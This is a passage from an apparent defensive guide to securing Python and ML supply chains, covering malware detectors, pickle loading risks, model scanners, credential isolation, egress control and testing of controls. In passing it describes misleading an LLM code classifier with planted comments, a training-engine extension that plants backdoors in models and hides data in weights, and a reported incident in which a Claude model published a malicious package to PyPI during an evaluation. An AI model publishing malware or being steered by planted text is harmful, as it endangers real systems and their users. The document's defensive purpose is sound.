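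This test used only 103 files, ten of them malicious, so a single missed file changes the detection rate by ten percentage points. In a larger test on 370 malicious packages, the models missed 59% of the specific malicious behaviours. The researchers recommend using language models to select packages for human review, but not to explain what a package does.

PyGuard, a system developed by Guo and colleagues, checks code against 304 patterns of behaviour taken from 18,137 packages, including harmless code that other scanners had wrongly flagged. In one malicious pattern, the code opens a connection to an outside machine and redirects the program's input and output through it, which gives the attacker a remote command line. PyGuard immediately flags code that matches a pattern seen only in malware. It sends ambiguous cases to GPT-4.1 with similar examples of malicious and harmless code.

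| Detector | Main test set | Newer packages | Disguised packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog (rules) | 94% found, 141 false alarms | 68% found, 69 false alarms | 81% found, 25 false alarms |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 98% found, 115 false alarms | 79% found, about 30 false alarms | 99% found, 637 false alarms |
| PyGuard | 99% found, 2 false alarms | 94% found, 5 false alarms | 99% found, 25 false alarms |

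The newer and disguised sets each contained about 1,000 benign packages. The researchers disguised the benign packages as well as the malicious ones, and GPT-4.1 alone flagged most of the disguised benign packages, apparently because it treated disguise itself as a sign of malicious code. Few honest publishers disguise their code, so this test is harsher than ordinary use.

PyGuard missed 19 malicious packages in the main test. Eight contained no malicious code themselves but imported a malicious dependency, six downloaded code while running, and five hid malicious code in non-Python files. One of those five, `mailreader`, hid its malware in a pickle file.

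GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and current models are much stronger, so these studies probably understate what language models can now detect. However, an attacker can add comments to malicious code to mislead the model into classifying the code as safe. A language model's approval should therefore never override a block from another check.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when malware is rare. Suppose a company receives 2,000 new package versions a month, and on average 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector finds 95% of malicious versions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would then raise about 20 false alarms a month and find a malicious version about once every five months.

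- The company receives 0.2 malicious versions a month, or one every five months.
- The detector correctly flags 95% of these, which is 0.19 a month.
- It also flags 1% of the 1,999.8 harmless versions, which is about 20 a month.
- Dividing 20 by 0.19 gives about 105 false alarms for each true one.

A reviewer who opens an alert therefore has less than a 1% chance of finding malware. At 15 minutes per alert, the work takes a manageable five hours a month, but after fifty false alarms in a row the reviewer may stop looking carefully. Detecting every malicious version would still leave 100 false alarms for each real detection, while reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 11.

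The same arithmetic applies to the sandbox detector of Mehedi and colleagues, which had a false alarm rate of about 1%. Because half of the packages they tested were malicious, 99% of its alarms were correct, but about 99% would be false in this company.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the real rate depends on what a team installs. Over 37 days in spring 2025, *One Detector Fits All* counted 216 malicious releases among 91,949 on PyPI, or about 1 in 425. A company that installs only established packages should see far fewer.

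A second check can remove many false alarms. On Guo and colleagues' main test set, a rule-based scanner called OSSGadget raised 2,000 false alarms. The researchers then passed the code it flagged to a language model given their patterns. False alarms fell to 192, while the detection rate fell only slightly, from 88.4% to 87.6%. A similar reduction would leave the company in the example with about two false alarms a month.

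### Adjusting a detector to an organisation's tolerance

PyPI started a malware scanning trial in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it produced too many false alarms. PyPI's maintainers had about 20 minutes a week for this work. A company has fewer packages to watch and can tolerate a higher rate of false alarms to catch more malware.

The classifier in *One Detector Fits All* gives each package a score, so an organisation can adjust it by choosing the score that triggers an alarm. The researchers set different limits on false alarms and compared the results on PyPI's uploads with those for 584 packages used by a multinational software company. Both sets cover the same 37 days:

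| Limit on false alarms | Malicious releases found on PyPI | False alarms, 91,949 PyPI releases | False alarms, 1,596 company releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 81 | 0 |
| 1% | 83% | 781 | 2 |
| 10% | 91% | 9,152 | 46 |
| 30% | 96% | 27,478 | 130 |

The target false-alarm rates were 0.1% for PyPI and 10% for the company. The company's actual rate was only 2.9%, presumably because established packages look less suspicious than the average upload. Its 46 false alarms come to about nine a week, which would take an hour and a half to review at ten minutes each. The 30% setting would take about four hours a week.

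Nobody attacked any of the company's packages during those weeks, so the study could not measure how many hijacked releases the detector would catch there. A team can get a partial estimate by running the detector at its chosen setting on copies of known malicious releases in an isolated environment.

### Why loading a model can run commands

A pickle file stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Some instructions import a Python function by name, and others call it with arguments stored in the file. Honest models use this to rebuild their arrays and layers, but Python will call almost any function the file names. This harmless example prints a message:

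```python
import pickle

class Demo:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran during loading",))

data = pickle.dumps(Demo())
pickle.loads(data)
```

When Python saves the object, it calls `__reduce__` and stores the function's name and its argument. The last line reads the data back and calls `print`, before the user has any object to inspect. An attacker would name a function that runs shell commands instead.

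The safetensors format, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this possibility. A safetensors file has a header listing each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. It has no instruction for importing or calling a function. The loading program copies the numbers into a model whose structure comes from separate code. The user then has to trust that code, as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. The format also cannot show whether somebody has trained the model to misbehave.

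Pickle is becoming less common in new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3%. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in about 45% of popular repositories in March 2025, but its sample included older models. Many repositories offer the same model in pickle and another format, so a team can often avoid pickle by choosing the other file.

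### What weights_only restricts

PyTorch's usual loading function, `torch.load`, reads pickle files. With `weights_only=True`, it allows only a short list of functions and classes, mainly those needed to rebuild arrays, and rejects any file that refers to anything else. This has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

The restriction also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained at least one model that the setting blocks. Users can permit more functions, but must then judge which ones are safe. Some libraries turn the setting off for all their users, including Flair, a text-processing library whose own models need functions the setting doesn't allow. A user who never calls `torch.load` directly may therefore have no protection, despite PyTorch's safe default.

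In 2025, the flaw CVE-2025-32434 showed that a malicious model could bypass `weights_only`. Digregorio and colleagues reproduced part of an attack in which a model plants an SSH key so that the attacker can log in to the machine. The malicious action happened when the model ran, after it had appeared to load successfully. PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw, but teams using older versions were exposed even if they had followed the standard advice. Restricted loaders therefore need security updates, and a model that loads without errors may still do harm later.

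Other supposedly safe formats have had similar problems. A flaw in the Keras framework (CVE-2025-1550) let an attacker make a `.keras` file run code even with safe mode on. Hugging Face added a scanning rule for it, but Digregorio and colleagues note that other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later.

### How well model scanners and restricted loaders work

A model scanner reads a file without loading it and reports the functions the file refers to. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 (25%) of the 706 harmless files that Qin and colleagues tested. The flagged files included all 21 in the sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". Hugging Face had also put a "caution" label on about a third of the files it had scanned, so users have little reason to take that label seriously.

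Scanners also miss malicious files. In a test described in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), researchers uploaded the same malicious pickle under several names. PickleScan flagged it when the name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but reported "not a pickle" when it ended in `.json` or `.keras`. Qin and colleagues also tested pickles packed in ways that PyTorch can open, and none of the three scanners they tried could read them. A team should treat a file that its scanner cannot read as having failed the check.

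Their own scanner, DITTO, follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and considers how the file uses each function. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it found all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers built the test set themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered while studying the other scanners, so an independent test would be useful.

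PickleBall is a restricted loader that adapts its list of permitted functions to each model. It analyses the source code of the library that produced the model, such as Flair, to work out which functions that library's models need, and blocks all others. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, adding less than 3% to loading time. An attacker could still try to misuse the permitted functions, but this is much harder than when any Python function can be called.

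Digregorio and colleagues later compared several tools on nearly the same models:

| Tool | Method | Harmless models flagged or refused | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 37.8% | 0% |
| `weights_only` | Restricted loader, one list | 37.8% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader, list per library | 20.5% | 0% |
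| RE-MOAT | Runs the model and watches it | 0% | 26.2% |

The results depend on the sample. In the study by Qin and colleagues, Fickling flagged almost every harmless file, and `weights_only` rejected more models than it does among popular repositories. RE-MOAT, the researchers' own tool, has a high miss rate because they and an earlier study define malicious files differently. It missed 21 files that the earlier study had called malicious, but 18 of them did little more than print a message. It missed none under the researchers' definition, which requires an attempt to compromise the machine.

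### What dynamic analysis adds

RE-MOAT loads or runs a model and records every request that the process makes to the operating system. It then compares the requests with a list of actions expected for that framework and stage of use. For example, a process loading a model is expected to read the model file but not to connect to a remote server. The lists need only 27 different entries to cover loading and running models in the main frameworks. Such short lists would not work for ordinary packages, because a web client has to open connections and a build tool has to start other programs.

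RE-MOAT also caught all 31 test attacks that exploited framework flaws or otherwise misused framework functions, without any rules for those particular attacks. One of the flaws was not yet public. The researchers then used RE-MOAT to load 77,974 models from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Some ran system commands, and others opened a remote command line for the attacker.

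That is about one malicious model in 3,400, though the researchers could not count any that RE-MOAT missed. They left out another 10,815 models, most of which needed extra libraries. They also tested only loading, so they would have missed malware that activates only when the model runs. RE-MOAT has no defence against malware that detects monitoring and suppresses its malicious behaviour. Because RE-MOAT loads the model, a team should use it only in an isolated container without credentials.

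The methods work best together. A scanner can reject known attacks with little computation, a restricted loader can block most unexpected functions, and dynamic analysis can check for harmful actions that the other two miss.

### Wrappers, templates and configuration

A model download often includes files besides the weights. These may include scripts that prepare requests and tidy up answers, prompt templates, and configuration files with text-generation settings. Package scanners miss these files because they did not come from a package index, and a check of the weights does not cover them.

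Arif, Lou and Zheng studied this gap in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026). They left the models unchanged and altered only a wrapper script and its configuration, which together added harmless text to the answers. They tried this with fifteen language and vision-language models. In the five main tests, the added text appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs. With file scanners or an output filter in place, it still appeared in 68% to 80%.

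Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have revealed the change, because accuracy on most tasks moved by less than two percentage points. A real attacker might add misleading disclaimers or promote certain products. The researchers also tried to reorder recommendations, but succeeded in only 17% of cases because many answers contained no list.

A wrapper is a program, so it can change the text that passes through it. The demonstration required some control over the settings on the machine running the wrapper, which an outsider would not usually have. Still, many teams review their packages carefully and then copy an example script from a model's page without reading it.

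Signing the complete bundle, including wrappers and configuration, stopped the attack, but signing only the weights did not. Somebody still has to read the files before the team signs them. The team should also be wary of settings such as `trust_remote_code` in the transformers library, which lets Python code from a model repository run on the user's machine.

### Where to screen and how to respond to alerts

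The best place to screen packages is the team's proxy or private index. The rule-based scan can run as soon as a version arrives, and the slower sandbox and language model checks can finish during the cooldown. The scanner should cover every file in the wheel, including startup hooks and data files, and compare the wheel with the previous version. A package's first startup hook deserves more attention than a network call that has been there for years. When the detection rules change, the team should rescan the packages it already stores.

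Model files need a separate entry point, because people usually download them from another site. A team could handle them like this:

1. Choose the safetensors file if the repository offers one, and leave the pickle copy behind.
2. If only a pickle file exists, scan it in an isolated container without credentials, then load it there with a restricted loader while recording its actions.
3. Convert the weights to safetensors in the same container, and check that the converted model gives the same answers.
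4. Review the scripts, templates and configuration as code, and record a hash for every file.
5. Copy the approved files to an internal store, and let training and serving machines load models only from there.

When a package triggers an alert, the proxy should hold that version and keep supplying the last approved one. A false alarm then causes little disruption, since most people can wait a day for an update. A reviewer then checks whether the flagged lines also appear in the project's public source and whether the package's purpose justifies what they do.

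The reviewer should also check at once whether any machine has installed the version, even before confirming that it is malicious, because attackers can use stolen keys within hours. If a machine has run the suspect version and the alert looks credible, the team should disconnect that machine and start its incident response. If the reviewer confirms malware that nobody has installed, reporting it to PyPI can still protect other users.

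False alarms help improve the rules, but any exception should be as narrow as an exception to a cooldown. The reviewer can approve one version by its hash, or adjust a rule that keeps flagging the same harmless code.

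## Limiting what a malicious library can reach

Some malicious packages will get past all the checks described so far, so a team should also limit what a package can do once it runs. An attack on a Microsoft package in November 2026 is a good test of these limits because the malware both stole stored secrets and requested new ones from cloud services.

### Two malicious releases of agent-framework

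`agent-framework` is a meta-package: it contains little code of its own and installs the packages that make up Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that somebody uploaded a malicious version, 1.26.1, to PyPI at 20:35 UTC on November 17. Version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later with nearly the same malware under different file names. PyPI had already quarantined the first version by then, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026), so the quarantine had not stopped the attacker from publishing. Both versions were gone by about 21:20 or 21:30, depending on the account.

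Each version launched its malware through a startup hook. The attacker chose file names that suggested diagnostics, such as `_telemetry.py`. The releases still installed the genuine core package, so applications kept working. The malware also set a marker that stopped child processes from launching it again, which avoided the mistake that had exposed the LiteLLM attack in March.

The malware first looked for credentials already on the machine. It took environment variables whose names contained words such as TOKEN or OPENAI, and read dozens of credential files, including those for Azure, Git, Docker and Hugging Face. It also searched the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes.

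It then requested new credentials in three ways:

- On Azure machines, it asked for managed identity tokens. A managed identity lets a machine use cloud services without a stored password. Any program on the machine can normally request a token from the metadata address, 169.254.169.254, which answers only from inside the machine.
- In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, it asked for an identity token that it could exchange for access to Azure.
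- In GitHub workflows, version 1.26.2 asked for similar identity tokens. This worked only if the workflow had permission to request them, and the tokens were useful only if Azure trusted that workflow.

The malware sent everything in one request to webhook.site, a public service that developers use to inspect web requests.

The losses were probably small. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives about 190,000 downloads a month, or roughly 200 in 45 minutes at the average rate. Read confirmed that the attacker's free webhook.site address captured at most 50 requests. There may have been fewer than 50 victims, since the malware ran each time Python started and one machine could send several requests. It is also unclear whether the requests for new tokens worked. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* relays a finding by the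 security company JFrog that the Azure DevOps request was malformed and would have failed. The malware could still have stolen the pipeline's existing access token from an environment variable.

Nobody has explained how the attacker gained the right to publish. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, wrote eight days later that the malicious code was never in the repository, but gave no cause. A one-day cooldown or a lock file made before that evening would have blocked both versions.

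### Separating installation, testing, training and release

Aikido considers automated builds the most exposed, because a fresh installation during those 45 minutes ran the malware with whatever access the job had. A team can reduce that access by splitting its work into four stages, none of which holds another's credentials:

| Stage | Outside code that runs | Credentials | Permitted network access |
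|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | The installer, perhaps build code | Read access to the package index | The package index |
| Testing | Every package in the image | Fake ones only | None, with attempts logged |
| Training | Every package in the image | One dataset, one checkpoint folder | Internal storage and experiment tracker |
| Release | A signing and upload tool | Publishing rights, for a few minutes | The registry that receives the release |

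Each stage needs its own machine or container. If the stages are only separate steps on one machine, malware like this can read the environment variables of other processes that belong to the same user. LiteLLM made this mistake in March, when a scanner could read the publishing token. A container normally hides processes outside it, unless it was started with access to the host's process list.

The testing stage needs isolation because it runs the malware. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Claude model that published a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation. Within an hour, the package had run on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner.

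The release stage should not install or import the packages under test. For a model, it can take the finished weights file, check its hash, sign it and upload it. For a Python package, the team can split a GitHub workflow into two jobs, which run on separate machines:

```yaml
permissions: {}

jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@<commit>
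        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: |
          python -m pip install --require-hashes -r build.lock
          python -m build --no-isolation
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@<commit>
        with:
          name: package
          path: dist/

  publish:
    needs: build
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: release
    permissions:
      id-token: write
    steps:
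      - uses: actions/download-artifact@<commit>
        with:
          name: package
          path: dist/
      - uses: pypa/gh-action-pypi-publish@<commit>
```

Only the second job can request an identity token, and it installs nothing from the project's lock file. If `agent-framework` 1.26.2 had been among the build packages, its request for a GitHub token would have failed, but it could still have added malicious code to the files in `dist/`, which the second job would then publish. The team therefore still has to compare the built package with its source.

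Storing a publishing token in the build service undermines this separation. In September 2025, attackers altered workflows in many repositories to send stored PyPI tokens to outside servers, although PyPI (2025) found no sign that anyone had used the tokens. Some projects publish JavaScript and Python packages from one repository, and PyPI (2025) warned in November that an intruder there can take the credentials for both indexes. Microsoft's `durabletask` package had a long-lived PyPI token among its GitHub secrets. In May 2026, an attacker used a stolen token to publish three malicious versions directly to PyPI, according to SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI*.

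The stages also need clean machines. After the axios attack, Microsoft (2026) warned that build machines run by customers can keep a malicious package in their caches. A team that runs its own machines should delete and recreate them after each job.

Installing packages without any credentials would have left the `agent-framework` malware with nothing to steal at that stage. But the startup hook would still have been in the finished image and would have run again in testing and training, so those later stages need their own limits.

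### Short-lived access to data and weights

Many teams give every training job one key to the whole storage account, so anyone who steals the key can reach everything in it. A fine-tuning job only needs to read the base model and one dataset, and write to a new checkpoint folder. It does not need to list other folders, delete anything or change permissions.

The scheduler that starts the job can create an identity with just these rights and remove it when the job ends. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them elsewhere, but malware inside a running job can request a new token whenever the job can, so narrow rights matter more in that case. If the storage service also refuses connections from outside the cluster's network, a stolen token will not work from the attacker's own machine.

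A stronger arrangement removes cloud credentials from the training process. Before training starts, a separate program copies the dataset to a local disk and mounts the copy read-only. The training process writes checkpoints to another local folder, and a second program uploads them. Only the two copying programs hold credentials, and they need very few packages. They should run in their own containers, because malware in the training process could otherwise read their keys. This arrangement takes disk space and may not suit datasets that are too large to copy, but it works well for most fine-tuning.

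#### Why changing passwords was not enough

Taylor advised victims to rotate (replace) every credential the affected environment could access. This makes stolen passwords and keys useless, but the attacker may already have used them. If the team puts the new secrets on a machine that still has the startup hook, the malware can steal them too.

Rotating stored secrets also does not cover the newly issued tokens, according to the security company SafeDep, quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). A managed identity has no password to change, and its tokens usually work until they expire. The team has to remove the identity's permissions instead, and check the cloud logs for anything the attacker did with them.

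#### Blocking the metadata address

A training container rarely needs the host machine's own identity, which often has broader rights than the job. On a machine that runs Docker, an administrator can block web requests from containers to the metadata address:

```
iptables -I DOCKER-USER -d 169.254.169.254 \
  -p tcp --dport 80 -j DROP
```

This rule would have stopped the malware from getting managed identity tokens on an ordinary Azure virtual machine. It would not have stopped requests on Azure's App Service, which supplies tokens through a different address, or requests for identity tokens in GitHub and Azure DevOps. It also does not cover containers that share the host's network. A job that relies on the machine's identity will stop working under the rule, so the team has to give the job a narrower identity before applying it.

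### Egress control on a training cluster

Egress control is harder for AI training than for most servers, because researchers' code fetches packages, downloads models and reports results while it runs. If an administrator blocks all internet access, jobs will fail, and someone will soon ask for an exception that allows all outbound traffic.

It is better to move the services inside first. The team's private index can supply packages, and its internal model store can replace direct downloads from Hugging Face. The team can run its own experiment tracker, the service that records settings and results. On a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a short policy can then limit training jobs to these services and to each other:

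```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-egress
  namespace: training
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
    - to:
        - podSelector: {}
        - namespaceSelector:
            matchLabels:
              kubernetes.io/metadata.name: training-services
```

The first destination covers the other containers in a distributed training job, and the second covers the internal index, model store, tracker and DNS server. All other destinations are blocked, including webhook.site and normally the metadata address.

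The policy works only if the cluster's network software enforces it. It generally has no effect on containers that share the host's network, as large training jobs often do to use fast connections between GPUs. Machines running those containers need a firewall outside the host. In either case, the team should start a test container and confirm that it cannot reach a forbidden address.

If a job must reach an outside service, the team can send its traffic through a proxy that allows only named hosts. Rules based on numeric addresses are less reliable, because many unrelated websites share the same addresses. The team also needs to restrict which names its internal DNS server looks up, because an unrestricted server will pass on queries that carry stolen data, as the fake `torchtriton` package's did.

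Against the `agent-framework` malware, the four measures would have done the following:

| Measure | Stored secrets | Newly issued tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating secrets afterwards | Useless to the thief from then on | Still valid until they expire |
| Blocking the metadata address | No protection | No managed identity tokens on ordinary machines; other routes still open |
| Allowlist for outbound connections | Could not leave | Could not leave |
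| No credentials or identity in the build | Nothing to steal there | Nothing to request there |

Of the four, only the outbound allowlist would have stopped the whole theft by itself. The malware had one fixed destination and did not retry if the request failed. A blocklist of known malicious sites might not have helped, because webhook.site is a legitimate service.

### How stolen data leaves through permitted services

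An allowlist controls which services a program can contact, but usually not whose account it uses there. If jobs may connect to a public experiment tracker, malware can log in with the attacker's key and record stolen passwords as if they were training results. A proxy would allow the connection because the host name is approved, and it cannot check the account unless the team also decrypts the traffic.

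According to StepSecurity, the malware in the `durabletask` attack used victims' own GitHub tokens to create public repositories and put the stolen data in them. Many build machines need to reach GitHub, and a rule that permits those connections would have let the data through.

| Permitted service | How data could leave | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Upload to the attacker's account | Internal store that only downloads |
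| Public experiment tracker | Results sent to the attacker's project | Internal tracker, or a separate program that uploads chosen results |
| Cloud storage | Copy to the attacker's storage account | Rule that permits only the team's accounts |
| GitHub | New repository or a comment | Internal copy of the code the job needs |
| DNS | Data hidden in the names it looks up | Server that answers only for approved names |

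Limits on outbound bandwidth help protect model weights. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 19 minutes. A limit of ten megabits per second would stretch this to about 31 hours, which gives the team time to notice. The limit doesn't protect access keys, which are small enough to send almost instantly.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines for GPU work

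A malicious package may also try to break out of its container and take over the host, where it could reach other people's jobs. An ordinary container offers the least protection because it shares the host's kernel.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the host. It handles most of the program's requests itself, so a flaw in the Linux kernel is harder to reach. For GPU work, though, it has to pass many requests on to NVIDIA's driver on the host, and a flaw in that driver may remain within reach.

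A virtual machine has its own kernel and, if the host assigns it a whole GPU, its own copy of NVIDIA's driver and container toolkit. An attacker who exploits the July 2025 toolkit flaw inside the virtual machine gains control of it, but would need a second flaw to reach the host. This barrier can fail too, since NHN Cloud later found malicious code on some of its hypervisors.

The best-known measurements of how much isolation slows programs are old. Young and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, found that gVisor made simple system calls 2.2 times slower, memory allocation 2.5 times slower and large downloads 2.8 times slower. In the worst case, opening files was 216 times slower, but gVisor's developers have since reworked file access, so that figure is probably out of date. Walters and colleagues (2014), in *GPU Passthrough Performance*, gave virtual machines direct access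 to a GPU and got 96% to 100% of normal speed, depending on the hypervisor. They did not test anything like today's servers with eight linked GPUs.

| Isolation | Kernel the malware can attack | Measured cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | Close to none | Reviewed code on a team's own machines |
| gVisor | Mostly gVisor's, plus the host's GPU driver | 2.2 to 2.8 times slower for several basic operations, on CPUs | Testing unfamiliar packages and models |
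| Virtual machine with its own GPU | The virtual machine's | 0% to 4% of GPU speed | Code from strangers, or several customers on one host |

gVisor would slow most training by less than these figures, because once the data is in GPU memory, a training step spends most of its time on calculations that need few system calls. Loading data from many small files could still be much slower. If opening a small image normally takes ten microseconds, opening a million takes ten seconds, and a 216-fold slowdown would turn that into 36 minutes. Packing the images into a few large files avoids most of this delay.

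None of these barriers would have stopped the `agent-framework` malware from stealing the job's own keys, because the keys were inside the sandbox with it. The choice of sandbox matters most when a machine runs jobs for people who do not trust each other.

### Why code in the training process can change the model

A training job has to hold the weights in memory and change them at every step. Any library loaded into the same process can find them, even if nobody passes the model to it. This harmless example looks through the objects in memory and prints the size of each linear layer:

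```python
import gc
import torch

for obj in gc.get_objects():
    if isinstance(obj, torch.nn.Linear):
        print(obj.weight.shape)
```

A malicious library could run the same loop and change the weights instead of printing their size. It would need no file access, password or network connection, so the measures described so far would neither block nor record the change. The altered weights would then leave the cluster through the normal release process.

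*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026) cites earlier work by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz in which a compromised Python dependency planted backdoors and stole weights through shared memory. The paper itself studies extensions to the engines that carry out a model's calculations, such as ONNX Runtime. These engines accept outside extensions to support many kinds of chips, and they give the extensions direct access to the numbers in memory to avoid slowing the calculations down.

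In the study's threat model, the attacker publishes a malicious extension or takes over a genuine one, and the victim installs it to speed up training. The extension runs with ordinary user rights and avoids opening connections or starting programs, because monitoring tools might notice. The training script, the original model and the compiler are all honest. An outside accomplice shares a secret with the extension in advance. The extension can reach a great deal in the training mode of one engine, ONNX Runtime, but only its declared inputs in another, NVIDIA's TensorRT.

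The first attack planted a backdoor, which makes a model give a wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The accomplice added a single doctored image to the training data. On its own, this image made the backdoor work in 0.3% of cases on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. When the extension detected the image and increased its influence on training, the backdoor worked in 97% of cases. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the rate rose from 0.1% to 93%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points.

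The second attack stole the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, which can take weeks of GPU time to find. The extension hid them in the finished weights or trained the model to reveal them when asked certain innocent-looking questions. The researchers recovered the settings from the weights without error in all 57 runs, across five language models with up to seven billion parameters. When they could only query the model, nine questions were enough to recover the settings.

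The stolen settings filled only 14 bits, but the method can hide other data. It spreads each bit over 1,024 weights, so a 40-character access key (320 bits) would need about 330,000 of the weights in a seven-billion-parameter model. The accomplice could not read the key until the model was released, and a short-lived key would have expired by then.

| Defence | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
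| Five malware scanners | No detection; their rules do not cover this kind of attack |
| Filters for doctored training data | Found 72% to 100% when at least 2.5% of the data was doctored, almost none at 0.5% or below |
| Tests of image models for backdoors | Missed a backdoor designed to evade them; the extension does not hide cruder ones |
| Backdoor scanner for language models | Rated every altered model harmless |
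| Inspection of the exported model's structure | No difference from a clean model |
| Summary statistics of activity and timing | No better than guessing |

Egress control is missing from the table because the researchers did not test it. They designed the attack to send nothing over the network during training, so there is no traffic for a network rule to block. Signature and provenance checks could expose a swapped extension, but not a malicious one from its real publisher.

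The study used small image models and old language models. The backdoor attack required the accomplice to get an image into the training data. There are no known cases of criminals using such an extension, and stealing passwords is much easier. Still, a team that trains models for many users has good reason to take the attack seriously, because the usual checks on data and finished models did so little against it.

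Rahaman and colleagues suggest restricting what each extension may access and rerunning some training steps on a different engine to compare the results. Both ideas need further work, because harmless extensions perform many of the same operations as malicious ones and two engines rarely produce exactly the same numbers. Comparing the results could probably reveal a crude change, but a small one might look like a rounding difference.

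The most practical defence for now is to load less code into the training process. A tracker client can run in a separate container and read results from a file. Tools for charts, notebooks or calling other companies' models can be left out of the training process. The team can switch off extension interfaces it does not use and require a full source review for any that remain. For its most important models, it can also repeat a short part of the training with only the framework and the engine's built-in components, and investigate if the two versions behave differently.

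## Testing the controls and responding to a compromise

A control can stop working without anyone noticing. One misspelt setting left a project without a cooldown, and LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule in the week of the October attack. A team should test its controls regularly and rehearse what to do when a malicious package gets through.

### Five tests and their pass conditions

| Test | How to run it | Pass condition |
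|---|---|---|
| Unapproved package | Request a harmless package that is not on the allowlist by name, from a Git address and as an uploaded wheel | All three attempts fail and appear in a log |
| Version younger than the cooldown | Request an exact version of an approved package published that day | The installer finds no matching version |
| Altered hash | Change one digit of a hash in a copy of the lock file, then build from it | The build stops with a hash error and produces no image |
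| Forbidden address | Try to connect from a training job | The connection fails and an alert arrives within five minutes |
| Named package version | Ask a colleague to find every image that contains it | A complete list within 15 minutes |

Each of the first four tests needs a matching request that should succeed. Without one, the tests would pass whenever the package server is down, because every forbidden installation would fail whether or not the controls work.

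For the cooldown test, pip can choose a version without installing it:

```
python -m pip install --dry-run --ignore-installed --no-deps \
  --only-binary=:all: "approved-package==<today's version>"
```

The same command should succeed with a version older than the cooldown.

This script tests the network rules from inside a training job:

```python
import socket

targets = [
    ("canary.example.com", 443),    # the team's own outside server
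    ("169.254.169.254", 80),        # cloud metadata address
    ("packages.internal", 443),     # internal package index
]
for host, port in targets:
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, port), timeout=5).close()
        print(host, "reached")
    except OSError:
        print(host, "blocked")
```

The test passes if the job reaches only the internal index. If jobs normally use a proxy, the team has to repeat the test through it, because a direct connection does not test the proxy's rules. To test for DNS leaks, the team should also look up a random name under a domain it controls and check whether the query reaches that domain's name server.

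If the team stores an SBOM for each image, the search for a package version can be one line:

```
grep -lF "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8" sboms/*.json
```

This works only if the SBOMs use Package-URL identifiers, one of the formats recommended in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that a reader can rule out any component that is not listed, which requires listing all transitive dependencies and producing a new SBOM for every build. A team can test its own SBOMs before an attack by planting a harmless package in three images: as a direct dependency in one, as a transitive dependency in another, and as copied source code in the third. The search will probably miss the copied code.

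Laptops, notebooks, build servers and training jobs often follow different rules, so the team should run the installation tests on each. A scheduled job can run the first four tests every week and after any change to the settings. A person has to do the search, which could be monthly.

### A few useful measures

The targets below are starting points for a medium-sized team.

| Measure | How to calculate it | First target |
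|---|---|---|
| Jobs running from locked images | Jobs whose image has a recorded digest and lock file, divided by all jobs | 95%, and 100% for models the team will release |
| Time to locate a package | From the question to a full list of images, jobs and machines | 30 minutes |
| Exceptions | Number open, and the age of the oldest | None older than 30 days without a new review |
| Time to revoke credentials | From the decision until the old credentials fail when tried | One hour |

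The team should count all jobs from the scheduler's records. An image registry has no record of images built on a laptop, so a percentage based on the registry would be too high. If 570 of last week's 600 jobs ran from locked images, the team meets the 95% target, but the other 30 may be the jobs with access to the most valuable weights, so somebody should also read the list of those 30.

A low number of exceptions can also be misleading, because people may have stopped asking for them and found a way around the rules. The team should therefore look at this number together with its count of unapproved packages.

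### What official guidance asks for

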